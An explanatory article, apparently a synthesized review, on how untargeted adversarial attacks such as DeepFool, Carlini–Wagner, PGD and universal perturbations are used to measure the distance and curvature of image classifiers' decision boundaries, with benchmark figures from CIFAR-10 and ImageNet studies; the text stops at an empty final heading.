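# What untargeted adversarial misclassifications reveal about decision boundary geometry

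## Decision boundaries and untargeted attacks

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to report that a change too small for a person to see can switch such a network's label from right to wrong. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, the change a perturbation, and the procedure that finds it an adversarial attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

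Most research on adversarial attacks is about security, but attacks can also be used to measure a network's decision boundaries. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions with different labels, and a successful attack is a short path from one region into another. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review built around this geometric view, explains why the same information is hard to get by other means. Nobody can write down the shape of a modern network's regions in closed form. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because the boundary is far from a typical image in most directions, whereas attacks find the directions in which it is very close.

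### From an image to a label

A network takes an image as a list of n numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. This research often uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of common objects, so n is 3,072. ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes, and n is roughly 268,000 for Inception v3, a network that researchers often attack.

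The layers of the network turn these n numbers into one raw score per class, the logit. Write f_i(x) for the logit that input x receives for class i. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The exponential function preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability and is the predicted label.

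Every possible input gets a label in this way, including images of pure static. The set of all inputs that receive label i is the decision region of class i. For the surface between two classes, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, use this definition:

B_ij = { x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) }

Two logits can tie at an input where a third class scores higher than both, and crossing B_ij there doesn't change the label. The decision boundary therefore includes only the part of B_ij where the tied logits are also the two highest. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the same surface without mentioning ties, as the set of points that have inputs with different labels arbitrarily close to them. The surface generally has one dimension fewer than the input space,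 so for CIFAR-10 it has 3,071.

Measuring the distance to a decision boundary requires a norm, which is a rule for the length of a perturbation δ. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of δ_1² + … + δ_n². The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations differently, so a boundary distance means little unless the norm is stated. For example, shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale) gives an l-infinity length of only 0.03 but an l2 length of about 1.74, while switching only one number from 0 to 1 gives a length of 1 under both norms.

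### The nearest wrong class

Let C(x) be the label the network gives to an image x, and suppose it matches the correct label y. A targeted attack on class t looks for a perturbation δ with C(x + δ) = t, while an untargeted attack only needs C(x + δ) ≠ y. Both normally require x + δ to be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Now let d_t(x) be the length of the smallest perturbation that produces label t, and d(x) the length of the smallest one that produces any wrong label. The inputs with a wrong label are simply the decision regions of all the wrong classes put together, and the closest point of a union is the closest point of whichever member comes nearest. So

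d(x) = minimum of d_t(x) over all classes t ≠ y

and d(x) can never be larger than any of the targeted distances. This small piece of logic is the reason untargeted attacks are useful for geometry. If the attack does its job, the length of the perturbation is the distance to the boundary, and the wrong label identifies the neighbour on the other side.

To compare the distances to different wrong classes, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran a strong targeted attack on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They recorded the average l2 length of the perturbations that reached the easiest wrong class, a randomly chosen one, and the hardest.

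| Collection | Easiest wrong class | Random wrong class | Hardest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest class is about twice as far away as the easiest on MNIST, three times as far on CIFAR-10 and seven times as far on ImageNet. The datasets differ in image size and in the network used, so the trend is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the choice of target matters more when there are more classes. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random target classes instead of all of them, so the true nearest class may be closer than 0.32. Their CIFAR-10 network labels only 80% of images correctly, which probably lowers the 0.17 figure because, as they point out, the easiest attack on an already misclassified image has length zero.

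Papers do not always use "untargeted" as defined above. Paiton and colleagues note that some use it for attacks that aim at the class with the second-highest logit on the unaltered image. Strictly, that is a targeted attack whose target comes from the network's own ranking, and this target need not be the nearest class. The distance to a class depends on both how far its logit trails the top one and how fast that gap closes as the image changes. A class that trails by 1 and closes the gap at 0.5 per unit of distance is 2 units away, while one that trails by 3 and closes it at 6 per unit is only half a unit away.

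### Smallest change or fixed budget

Attack algorithms solve one of two optimization problems. A minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

Measuring the boundary distance means searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Gradient methods cannot handle this condition directly, because the label changes in jumps and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner, working with targeted attacks, replaced the condition with a penalty. They minimize the perturbation's size plus c times the amount by which the target's logit falls short of the highest other logit, which is zero once the target leads. If c is too small, the search hardly leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary with a larger perturbation than necessary. They therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to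 look for the smallest c that still works. Paiton and colleagues use an untargeted variant, which requires only that *some* wrong logit exceed the correct one. DeepFool, an older untargeted attack, treats the network as if it were linear at each step.

A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε in advance and makes the network as wrong as possible within it:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

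Here L is the loss, which training reduces. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which grows as p_y, the predicted probability of the correct class, shrinks.

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by pretending that the loss is linear near x. Under that assumption, a perturbation changes the loss by the sum of each pixel change times the matching entry of the gradient. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss:

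x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The total effect grows with the number of pixels while the l-infinity length stays at ε, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of this attack as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that premise. The networks consist of many linear pieces joined at their boundaries, and the gradient at x describes only the first of the many pieces that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses.

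Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

x^(k+1) = Π( x^(k) + α · sign(∇L(x^(k), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. For the l-infinity norm, that just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and researchers often repeat it from several.

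Neither method stops at the boundary, so its results don't necessarily show which boundary is nearest. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + Σ exp(f_j − f_y)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes, and it keeps growing as long as some wrong logit can pull further ahead. Suppose an image has two competing classes in perpendicular directions. Class A's logit trails the correct class's by 1 and gains 1 per unit of l2 distance, so its boundary is 1 unit away. Class B's trails by 4.5 and gains 3 per unit, so its boundary is 1.5 units away. A minimum-norm attack should return A. With a budget of 3, however, A can lead by at most 2 and B by 4.5, so the highest loss lies well inside B. A successful fixed-budget attack is guaranteed to land in the nearest class only when the budget is too small to reach any other.

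Goodfellow and colleagues' results show FGSM pushing images well past the decision boundary. Two classes tie on a boundary, so neither can have a probability above 50% there. Yet when they ran FGSM on a CIFAR-10 network, the network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The attack's starting point may matter too. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times around single images and found many widely separated maxima with very similar loss, so the loss value alone doesn't identify the nearest class.

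### What success and failure prove

A successful attack produces an input on the far side of a decision boundary. The straight line from the original image to that input must cross the boundary, so a success proves only that the distance from the image to the boundary is at most the length of the perturbation. This upper bound can be loose. On the same CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed an average l2 change of 0.85, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.17.

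*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the distances found by a strong attack with exact minimum distances. It computed the minimums with Reluplex, a program that either proves that no input within a given radius has a different label or finds one. The tests used ten MNIST images with all nine wrong targets for each, and narrowed the radius by binary search. In the l-infinity norm, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases on a standard network (one trained only on unaltered images). In those cases, the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.042 against a true minimum of 0.038, an average excess of about 12%. In many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Images on which the attack did poorly for one target also tended to give poor results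 for others, so trying every class and keeping the best result only partly corrects the error. The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, so the 12% figure may not carry over to large networks.

A failed attack proves nothing about the boundary. The classic example is defensive distillation, a training method that reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner broke it with a 100% success rate and worked out why the older attacks had failed. The method makes the logits roughly 100 times larger. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't move the boundary, since f_i = f_j still holds at the same inputs. But it pushes the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, so attacks that follow this gradient fail. Burfitt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in ordinary networks that they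 had trained for too long. Far from the boundary, gradients often vanished and FGSM became much less effective.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is the best-known way to move decision boundaries away from images. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as choosing the network's weights to minimize the average, over the training images, of the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. In practice, the trainer attacks the current network, usually with PGD, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and repeats both steps throughout training.

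In a small test, Carlini and colleagues showed that adversarial training had moved the decision boundaries of their MNIST network farther from the inputs, rather than only making attacks fail, as distillation did. For the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both the standard and adversarially trained versions of the network, the exact l-infinity distance to the boundary rose from an average of 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

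Adversarial training also affects transfer, which occurs when a perturbation made using one model fools another. Transfer is a rough sign that the two models have decision boundaries in similar places. In an early MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM images made using a standard network produced a 19.6% error rate on an adversarially trained one, while images made using the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the standard one.

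Exact distances to the decision boundary are infeasible to compute for large networks, so researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a stated limit on perturbation size. This is also an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one, and it tends to fall as attacks improve. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network, but RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust accuracy, now lists it at 44.04%. RobustBench's basic test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence and ranks networks by the lowest accuracy found.

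As of mid-2026, the best robust accuracy on that leaderboard for CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, is 73.71%. The network that achieved it, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard's standard network has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. A variant called MeanSparse would rank first by AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, and Bunzel (2026) ranks it that way in *VanillaBench*. A tailored attack has since reduced MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 73.10%.

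A verifier gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's label. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, the share of images certified this way can never exceed the share that survives AutoAttack. The two shares are nearly equal for one small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at 32.24% certified and 32.64% under attack, but that network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

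## DeepFool and the search for the nearest wrong class

DeepFool was one of the first attacks designed to measure how far an image is from the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) presented it as an alternative to an optimization by Szegedy and colleagues, which was accurate but slow, and to FGSM, which was fast but used much larger perturbations than necessary. Newer attacks find far shorter perturbations than DeepFool, but some still use its rule for choosing which wrong class to aim at.

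### Stepping to the closest linearized boundary

Suppose first that every logit is a linear function of the image. Write f_0 for the logit of the label that the network gives the original image. A wrong class k ties with it where the gap between f_0 and f_k closes, and for linear logits the points where this happens form a flat hyperplane. The gap closes fastest in the direction ∇f_k − ∇f_0, at a rate of ‖∇f_k − ∇f_0‖ per unit of l2 distance. The distance to the hyperplane is therefore the gap divided by this rate:

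D_k = |f_k − f_0| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_0‖

The decision region around the image is a polyhedron whose faces are pieces of these hyperplanes. The class with the smallest D_k lies behind the nearest face.

Real logits are not linear, so DeepFool treats them as linear only for one step at a time:

1. Compute all the logits and their gradients at the current point.
2. Find the wrong class with the smallest D_k.
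3. Move a distance D_k in the direction ∇f_k − ∇f_0.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The chosen class can differ from one step to the next. Because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% at the end to push the image across. An l-infinity version divides the gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences. Its step changes every pixel by the same amount, so it resembles an FGSM step, except that D_k determines the class and the step size.

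Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks. They divided the l2 length of each perturbation by the l2 length of the image and averaged the results.

| Network and images | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues' method | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
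| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | – | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | – | 4.7% |

The comparison with FGSM is a little unfair, because FGSM used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool fits the size to each image. Still, FGSM's cruder measurements were misleading when the researchers trained Network in Network further on FGSM images. They exaggerated the improvement in robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool detected.

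DeepFool typically changed the label in fewer than three iterations. One iteration would be enough if the logits were exactly linear, but the first step could end far from the boundary if their slopes changed a lot along the way. Quick convergence therefore suggests that the hyperplane computed at the image approximates the nearby boundary fairly well, as it would if the boundary were locally flat.

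This is only indirect evidence. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, with no guarantee that it has found the nearest boundary point. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so one can check a perturbation by measuring the cosine of the angle between it and the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found an average of 0.89 for DeepFool on a small CIFAR-10 network, but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10. In the larger networks, therefore, the gradient changes direction considerably between the image and the boundary, even though DeepFool needs only a few steps to get there. Direct curvature measurements, which the next section covers, are a better test of flatness.

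### The runner-up and the nearest class

As the previous section noted, the class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest one. To see how this affects different attacks, take an input with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with the logits

f_A = 3, f_B = 4x₁ + 1, f_C = x₂ + 2

At the origin, the logits for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 2, so the label is A and the runner-up is C. Class C trails A by 1 and gains 1 on it per unit of distance, so its boundary is 1 unit away. Class B trails by 2 but gains 4 per unit, so its boundary is only 0.5 units away. Because these logits are linear, DeepFool reaches B's boundary at (0.5, 0) in one step.

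An attack can instead follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, which adds up the gradients of the wrong logits, each weighted by the probability of its class. B has a probability of 0.09 and C of 0.24, so the gradient is 0.09 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1), or about (0.36, 0.24). A straight line in this direction crosses B's boundary after 0.60 units, about 20% farther than necessary, because part of the movement only raises C's logit. The line can even cross a more distant boundary first. If B's slope were 2.1 instead of 4, B's boundary would still be nearest, at 0.95, but a line from the origin along the new gradient would cross C's boundary first, after 1.26 units.

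The same thing happens in real networks. AutoAttack, RobustBench's basic test, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, computed D_k for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacked the nine with the smallest values. On several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, their attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on some where AutoAttack failed. In two of the ImageNet examples, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. The attacks had a fixed budget, so these successes don't prove that the low-ranked classes were the nearest.

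MALT computes its ranking only once, at the original image. It can still work if the gradients change along the way, as long as the order of the ratios stays roughly the same. Melamed and colleagues proved that gradients change little around the data, but only for a simple two-layer network whose training data fill only a few dimensions of the input space, and only for movement perpendicular to those dimensions. Their evidence for large networks is empirical.

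### The margin loss

In untargeted form, the penalty that Carlini and Wagner put on the logits is

g(x′) = max( f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′), 0 )

where y is the correct class and the inner maximum runs over all wrong classes k. The quantity f_y − max f_k, often called the margin, is positive while the label is correct and zero on the boundary. As in the targeted version, the attack minimizes the perturbation's size plus c times the penalty, here ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ).

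Unlike cross-entropy, this loss stops decreasing once the input crosses the boundary. Because it uses the logits, it also avoids the vanishing gradients that made older attacks fail against defensive distillation.

But the inner maximum selects the class with the highest wrong logit at the current point, so the runner-up problem returns. Starting from the origin in the example above, the highest wrong logit is C's, so the attack increases x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. This raises C's logit while B's stays at 1, so C remains the runner-up until the search reaches C's boundary at (0, 1). The measured distance is 1, twice the true value, and more iterations would not help because the search has reached a local minimum. Starting from a point with x₂ = 0 and x₁ above 0.25 would avoid this, because B is the runner-up there. Careful evaluations therefore restart the attack from random points or target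 several wrong classes separately, and keep the shortest result.

### When gradients mislead

All of the attacks above use the gradient at one point to predict the network's behavior farther away. If that gradient is close to zero, or unrelated to what happens a little farther on, the boundary can look more distant than it is, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose the correct logit leads by 1 and the boundary is 1 unit away, but the slope at the image is only 0.01 because most of the change happens near the boundary. DeepFool would take a step of 100 units. The label might well change, but the perturbation would be 100 times too long. A fixed-budget attack facing the same gradient might not find the boundary at all, and the network would appear robust.

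*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 attack implementations. It scores each one by how close its perturbations come, over a set of images, to the shortest found by any tested attack. An attack that matches the shortest perturbation on every image scores 100%. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool scored 67.2% in the l2 norm. Another network used the k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output can jump abruptly as the input changes. There, DeepFool's three implementations scored about 1%, even though they produced a wrong label on 92% to 100% of the images. The boundary was still close to the images, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 95.8% on the same network.

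The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2018, gets around masked gradients by using only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image the same, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. Repeating this moves the image along the boundary, closer to the original. The attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them leave the label wrong, the share expected near a flat boundary.

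HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, needs fewer queries because it estimates the boundary's normal. It first uses binary search between the original image and a misclassified one to find a point on the boundary. It then tries many small random changes u_1, …, u_B around that point and records φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average

(1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

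points roughly along the normal, into the wrong region. At the point (0.5, 0) in the three-class example, a small change produces label B if it increases x₁ and label A if it decreases x₁. Multiplying by φ_b makes all the x₁ components positive, while the x₂ components have random signs and cancel out. The attack then steps along the estimated normal, uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats.

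The estimate gets harder in high dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given normal. For a flat boundary in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, 100 random changes of equal length give an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.14. With 10,000 changes, it rises to about 0.82. Label-only attacks can also end in a class that isn't the nearest, since the starting image influences which part of the boundary they explore.

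AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, deals with masking by combining four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- APGD aimed at each of the nine highest wrong logits, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that builds on DeepFool's linearization, aimed at the same nine classes.
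- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image for up to 5,000 steps and needs only the network's outputs.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the three-class example, this gives (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, roughly the effect of defensive distillation, leaves the ratio at 0.5. Such scaling doesn't change DeepFool's ratio either, provided the attack works on the logits. But k-winners-take-all causes a different problem that scaling can't fix. Two implementations of FAB also scored below 2% on that network in AttackBench, so an evaluation that relied on linearization alone would have badly overestimated its boundary distances.

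AutoAttack tests a single budget, so by itself it doesn't measure distance to the boundary. Researchers can measure that distance with any fixed-budget attack by repeating it at different budgets. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved the budget until they had one at which the attack succeeded and one at which it failed, then narrowed the range by binary search. With this procedure, APGD did about as well as the best minimum-norm attacks.

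### How much shorter the best perturbations are

DeepFool's perturbations are too long because they overshoot the boundary and approach it at an angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues estimated the overshoot by shrinking the perturbations. On a ResNet-18, most of them still changed the label when shrunk to just over 90% of their original length, so overshooting accounts for only a small part of the excess.

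Their attack, SuperDeepFool, mainly corrects the angle. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the boundary's normal at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the normal. The resulting perturbation is shorter and points more directly at the boundary, but may not quite reach it. If it doesn't, the attack runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the correction. The table compares median l2 distances for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. ALMA is another minimum-norm attack, based on a general method for constrained optimization.

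| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

SuperDeepFool's distances are 65% to 71% shorter than DeepFool's on the standard networks and 41% shorter on the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the correction increased the average number of gradient computations from 14 to 25, still far fewer than the 90,000 used by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

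DeepFool's error varies between networks, so it can distort comparisons as well as individual distances, even when the networks are ranked correctly. The median boundary distance of the adversarially trained ImageNet network is 4.4 times that of the standard one when measured with DeepFool, but about nine times when measured with SuperDeepFool.

The newest benchmark no longer includes DeepFool, so these 2023 figures remain the most direct measure of its error. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer minimum-norm attacks on 30 defended networks and recorded the shortest perturbation found for each image. They then looked for combinations of attacks that nearly match these results with a limited number of passes through the network. Judged over a range of perturbation sizes, their combination with 12,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on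 12 of 13 new networks in the l2 norm and 10 of 13 in the l-infinity norm.

In the l2 norm, the combination uses 4,700 of its 12,000 passes on runs aimed at particular wrong classes, even though any wrong label counts as a success. The selection procedure added an attack only if it improved the overall result, so ordinary untargeted runs must have missed closer boundaries on some images. In the l-infinity norm, only 100 passes go to targeted runs and 8,700 go to random restarts. But the targets were again the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, so the benchmark could miss a nearby class that ranks 18th or 52nd, like those in Melamed and colleagues' examples.

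### Boundary distance during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to test whether training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. One might expect it to, since a more distant boundary should help the network classify similar images correctly. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured the average distance to the boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

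Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It kept falling even after the error rates had almost stopped improving. The l2 and l-infinity distances followed the same pattern, and test images were no closer to the boundary than training images. A fully connected network trained on MNIST showed a smaller decline. The abstract also reports the effect for CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results for a later version.

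The researchers then replaced half of each training batch with images perturbed by PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance declined only slightly and stayed fairly high. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the l2 distance was nearly twice that of the standard network. The PGD perturbations were limited in the l-infinity norm, so the protection carried over to the l2 norm.

A lack of network capacity does not explain the decline in distances under standard training, because adversarial training kept the boundary farther away with the same architecture. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation either, since the distances were already falling while the test error was still improving. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss contributes to the decline. Misclassified images produce a high loss, so training moves the boundary towards them. Once the boundary passes them,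 they count as correctly classified images that are very close to it. Consistent with this, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distances kept shrinking under both kinds of training. But the correctly classified images also seemed to get closer in general, so newly corrected mistakes probably explain only part of the decline.

DeepFool's weaknesses make these findings less certain. It gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so the average distances could fall because the attack became more accurate during training, not because the boundary moved. But the networks were small, and DeepFool's error in direction was modest on the small network that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested. Mickisch and colleagues also describe applying DeepFool to softmax probabilities instead of logits. As a network becomes more confident,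 these probabilities flatten out around the images, which would tend to make the measured distances too long late in training and so hide a decline rather than create one. Mickisch and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements with stronger attacks, or with verification methods that give lower bounds.

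## Universal perturbations and the curvature of boundaries

DeepFool finds a separate perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used it to build single perturbations that each change a network's label on most images. Such a perturbation has to cross the boundaries near thousands of unrelated images, and it can stay small only if those boundaries have similar orientations or shapes.

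### One perturbation for most images

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and works through a set of training images:

1. Add v to the next image. If the label changes, go on to the following image.
2. If it doesn't, run DeepFool on the perturbed image to find a short extra step across the boundary, and add this step to v.
3. If v is now longer than a set limit, replace it with the closest vector within the limit.
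4. Keep going through the images until v changes the label on a large enough share of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class. They limited v to 2,000 in the l2 norm or 10 in the l-infinity norm, for pixel values from 0 to 255. Each limit is about 4% of the average image's norm. The table shows the fooling rate, the share of 50,000 other images whose predicted label changed when they added v.

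| Network | l2 limit | l-infinity limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The algorithm needs few images. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The perturbations also transfer between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images, and the one for GoogLeNet fooled the other five on 39% to 46%.

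A few labels account for many of the errors. For each ImageNet class, the researchers recorded which wrong label GoogLeNet gave to most of its perturbed images. The classes fell into separate groups, and most classes in a group were given the same wrong label. A conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows one group that includes refrigerators, wardrobes, televisions and quilts. Nothing in the algorithm favours particular labels, so the researchers suggested that these dominant labels have especially large decision regions. The grouping alone doesn't confirm this, because a region could be easy to reach in the direction of v without being large overall.

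Training on universal perturbations gave little protection. The researchers trained VGG-F for five more epochs, adding one of ten precomputed perturbations to about half of the images. A new universal perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round with fresh perturbations, the rate was 80.0%. The same network has many universal perturbations, and those from different runs are nearly perpendicular, so a network that learns to resist ten of them can still be fooled by others.

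### Why random noise rarely crosses a boundary

A random vector with an l2 length of 2,000 changes CaffeNet's label on only 10% of images, compared with about 85% for the universal perturbation. In a high-dimensional space, an image has to move very far in most directions before it reaches a boundary.

Suppose an image is at distance r from a flat boundary with unit normal n, and moves a distance t in a random unit direction u. This brings it closer to the boundary by t(u · n), so it crosses when t = r / (u · n). The squares of the d components of u add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and by symmetry the same is true of the component along n. The size of u · n is therefore typically about 1/√d, which gives

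distance in a random direction ≈ √d · r

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. If the nearest boundary is 0.25 away in the l2 norm, the distance in a random direction is about 14, which is the length of a perturbation that changes every number in the image by a quarter of the full brightness range. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the distance varies with u and half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

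Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also showed that if an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, the distance to the boundary drops to about √(d/m) · r, where r is the length of the shortest perturbation overall. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one. They also fooled a network with an imperceptible pattern made of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

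To test the rule, they measured the distance to the boundary within random subspaces, using 1,000 images on each of four networks, and divided it by √(d/m) · r. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the subspace had only 1% of the dimensions. At that size, their proof applies only if balls with a radius of at least 500r fit against both sides of the boundary without crossing it. The close match suggests that boundaries are nearly flat in most directions. It doesn't rule out strong curvature in a few directions, because a random subspace would contain only a small component of each one.

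Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, worked out how rarely random noise crosses a flat boundary. If the noise can be up to k times as long as the shortest perturbation, the chance that one random draw crosses is at most

½ (1 − 1/k²)^(d/2)

For CIFAR-10, this is below 10⁻²⁷ at k = 5 and about one in ten million at k = 10.

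They compared this theory with small networks trained to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack worked on about 90% of test images, and they tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. At least one perturbation changed the label for only 2.6% of the images at k = 5, and for 41% at k = 10. On ImageNet, where d is about 150,000, the figure for a ResNet-50 at k = 10 was 2.5%. Training with random noise barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to attacks and greatly lowered their accuracy.

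Random noise is much weaker than an attack, but the 41% is far too high for a flat boundary. By the formula, 2,000 draws at k = 10 should change the label for at most 0.02% of images. This may be because the boundaries bend towards the images in some directions, or because the attack overestimated the shortest distance. If the true distance were half as long, the noise would be 20 times as long as the shortest perturbation, and at least one of the 2,000 draws would nearly always cross the boundary.

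### Flat and curved boundary models

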